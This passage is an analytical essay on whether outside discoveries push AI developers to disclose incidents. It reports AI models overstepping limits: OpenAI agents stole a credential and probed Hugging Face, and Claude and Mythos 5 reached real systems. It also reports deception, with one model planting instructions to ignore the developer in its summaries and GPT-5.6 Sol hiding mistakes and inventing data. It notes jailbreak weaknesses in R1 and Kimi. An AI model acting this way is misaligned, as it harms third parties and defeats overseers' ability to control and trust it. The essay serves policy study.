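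OpenAI was partly right. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the August report had described the theft of one user's credential to reach a file about biology. The researchers said the probing went beyond what the report described. The report had also said the early collection of Hugging Face credentials appeared unrelated to the later breach. A reader would probably have thought the May event was a curiosity, but Wiedermann-Moeller saw it as a missed chance to prevent the July attack.

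Most of the disclosure models treat a fact as either published or withheld. In this case, OpenAI had mentioned the event, and the outsider showed that it was more serious than OpenAI's description suggested. It's unclear whether OpenAI knew about the probing in August and left it out, or learned about it from him. OpenAI said it had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity he flagged, which fits the second possibility slightly better.

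### The schedule for publishing incidents

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to make it public. Staff who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. Cases that need little further work should come out within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Larger investigations have no fixed deadline, though OpenAI may publish an early notice.

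Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery can't have prompted this schedule, although the story about his discovery appeared on the day OpenAI published the framework. OpenAI had promised the schedule on 5 September, and he made his discovery in the following week or so. The later outside discoveries didn't prompt the August technical report either, because OpenAI was already planning one in July, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

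The wiki report is a much better candidate for a case in which outside discovery encouraged disclosure. OpenAI promised a framework the day after the researchers published, and in the same statement acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode. But other pressures had been building since July. Lawmakers were asking questions, the company said it was working with dozens of government agencies, and Hugging Face had shown that misalignment could harm other businesses. The wiki report probably determined when OpenAI acted, and perhaps how far it went, but OpenAI might have written some kind of framework anyway.

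The six cases it released on the same day are more relevant than the schedule itself to whether outside discovery encourages disclosure. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol tried during training to conceal its mistakes and invent missing historical data. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either of these, yet the company disclosed them after being exposed over something outsiders could see. This would not have happened if outside discovery simply replaced disclosure. It fits Frenkel and colleagues' model, in which a company is penalised when its audience concludes that it had known about a problem all along. A company that has damaged its reputation for candour can repair it only by publishing something it was not forced to reveal.

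OpenAI chose those six cases, though. It said they didn't cover everything it knew or the full range of severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general, which suggests that six was a small sample, although the two counts may use different definitions.

The schedule is also weakest where other people have most at stake. The slow track, which has no deadline, is generally for complex cases involving third parties. OpenAI says the Hugging Face case would have been on it, and the wiki episode, which seems to have led to the schedule, could well have been too. In such cases the company has to warn the victims and shouldn't publicize a weakness before it is fixed, but neither reason requires an open-ended delay. Project Zero works with a 90-day deadline.

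OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU code of practice, which requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Those reports go to officials, so the code doesn't settle what developers should tell the public. OpenAI's framework goes further than the code in one respect, by covering behaviour that has harmed nobody.

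### Searches that an outside check set off

Anthropic looked through its own records that summer too. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. All three happened during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner built. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

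Anthropic had found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as bad, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published on 9 September 2026.

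Anthropic found the fourth incident itself because it was preparing for METR, and then disclosed it. The economic models leave out this route to disclosure. They usually assume that a company either has a fact or doesn't, but a company with millions of records may not know what they contain until it must hand some of them over. The same account also suggests that a full scan takes so many resources that a developer might not run one without a reason.

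In another case, an outside tester published first. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time, so it was reporting a weakness in its own procedures as well as in the model. Anthropic followed 80 days later with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which looked into why the model had behaved that way. This analysis added to UK AISI's account without replacing it, because a developer can study its own model more closely than an outside tester can.

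### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's check of Anthropic's August risk report depended on Anthropic's help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a long chain of claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It rated that risk as low, up from very low in February. Outsiders can test the released models, but much of the argument concerns how Anthropic trains and monitors models internally, and the public version omits some of the evidence.

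Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

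METR showed that an evaluator can tell readers something useful about examples it can't publish. In Ebert and Schneider's model, an outsider encourages disclosure by revealing that a company is holding something back. METR revealed that and also told readers that the withheld examples were unfavourable, which should make them more suspicious of the next gap in a risk report.

Anthropic could have prevented this, because the terms of the review let it redact any part or veto the whole. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that their conclusions didn't change during its review of the draft. It is mildly reassuring that Anthropic let a critical review through. But outsiders can't easily monitor vetoes, because they may never hear of a review that a company blocked. If favourable and unfavourable reviews were equally common and a company vetoed half of the unfavourable ones, two-thirds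 of the published reviews would be favourable.

The terms had improved by the next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on 5 November:

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harm from misaligned models | AI that speeds up AI research |
| What METR could see | The internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
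| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What METR could tell readers about redactions | Stated that there were none | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material |
| Conclusion | Low risk is the best guess, but the report's case is inadequate | Catastrophic risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

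The right to mention redactions matters because it stops a developer from hiding that it has withheld information, without requiring it to reveal trade secrets. Jurkovic and colleagues were engaged before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected later work to have different terms, so the new arrangements don't seem to be a reaction to their criticism.

In both reviews, the developer had to share information with the evaluator before the outside check could take place. A developer that gave METR nothing would have received neither the criticism nor the endorsement. This kind of check will encourage disclosure if the public rewards developers for submitting to critical reviews, but if the public remembers only the criticism, developers that share nothing will look better by comparison.

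### Moonshot and DeepSeek

The developers so far are American, and they already published a good deal. Two Chinese developers responded differently to outside tests.

In the summer of 2026, Mindgard, an AI security company, reported a weakness in the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi models. Moonshot pointed to the refusal rates in its internal tests. A high refusal rate doesn't rule out such a weakness. A model could refuse 99% of 10,000 harmful requests in an ordinary test and still fail almost every time against one particular technique, and an attacker would care only about that failure. Outsiders also can't check an internal rate without knowing what the requests were and how the company judged the answers. Moonshot's figure therefore differs from the label in Grossman's apple example, on which the seller could not lie.

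Moonshot responded to the outside finding by publishing a rate without the test behind it, so readers have to take the claim on trust. The reply would have been real disclosure if Moonshot had published the test too. Companies probably often respond this way, since it takes almost no effort and sounds like evidence.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper that explained the training and reported scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but included very little about safety. Later that month, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 harmful prompts from a public benchmark, and the model blocked none of them. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper that included safety results. DeepSeek judged R1 about as safe as one of OpenAI's earlier models, and safer when combined with a separate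 system that filters risky conversations. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could get dangerous content from the model.

DeepSeek's admission in September followed an outside failure in January, but the journal's review is a simpler explanation for it than crowding in. The referees asked for more information about safety, and DeepSeek added some. They may have asked because they had heard about the January tests, in which case outsiders had an indirect effect. Either way, the referees, unlike Cisco, could hold up a paper that DeepSeek wanted to publish.

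The better of R1's two safety ratings applies only when the model runs with DeepSeek's filter, and people can run it without the filter because its weights are open. DeepSeek's paper also doesn't seem to have started a habit of disclosure, as the company's grades from the Future of Life Institute in 2026 were among the lowest.

### Cases that leave no headline

Developers mostly published more after these outside findings. In nearly every case, though, someone could make the developer worse off for staying silent. The US government could keep Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI had damaged another company's systems and then faced reporters, regulators and lawmakers. DeepSeek needed the approval of referees. Mindgard appears to have had no such leverage over Moonshot, and it got the least informative reply. This agrees with the models in which outside discovery encourages disclosure only when hiding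 a flaw would hurt the developer enough, but a handful of famous cases can't establish the rule.

Developers also tended to publish something different from what the outsiders had found. Anthropic explained how its classifiers worked, and OpenAI described what had happened in its training runs. This benefits the public because each document adds new information, but it also means that counting pages or incidents wouldn't show whether the developer had answered the original question.

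The bigger difficulty is that increases in disclosure are more likely to become known than cutbacks. A new framework or a suspended model makes news. When a developer drops a test from its next system card because outsiders already cover it, there is no announcement and often nobody notices. Suppose outside findings lead ten developers to publish more and ten to publish less. If the press reports eight of the increases and one of the cutbacks, anyone collecting cases will conclude that outside findings encourage disclosure eight times as often as they discourage it, when the two are equally common.

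Cases in which a report led to nothing are nearly as hard to find. Barton-Cooper's unanswered email to xAI is public only because he wrote about it. Researchers bound by a bounty's confidentiality terms can't do the same, so the programmes with the strictest terms will seem to have the fewest unresolved complaints. The Foundation Model Transparency Index partly avoids this problem because its team asks every company the same questions, which allowed them to see that OpenAI had stopped naming its supplier of computing power. But the index doesn't record what outsiders had found in the meantime.

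A fairer sample would include every flaw that outsiders reported in a given month, whether or not it made headlines. Someone could then compare each developer's next few system cards with its earlier ones. The sample would need both published and private reports, and only developers or a clearinghouse could supply the private ones.
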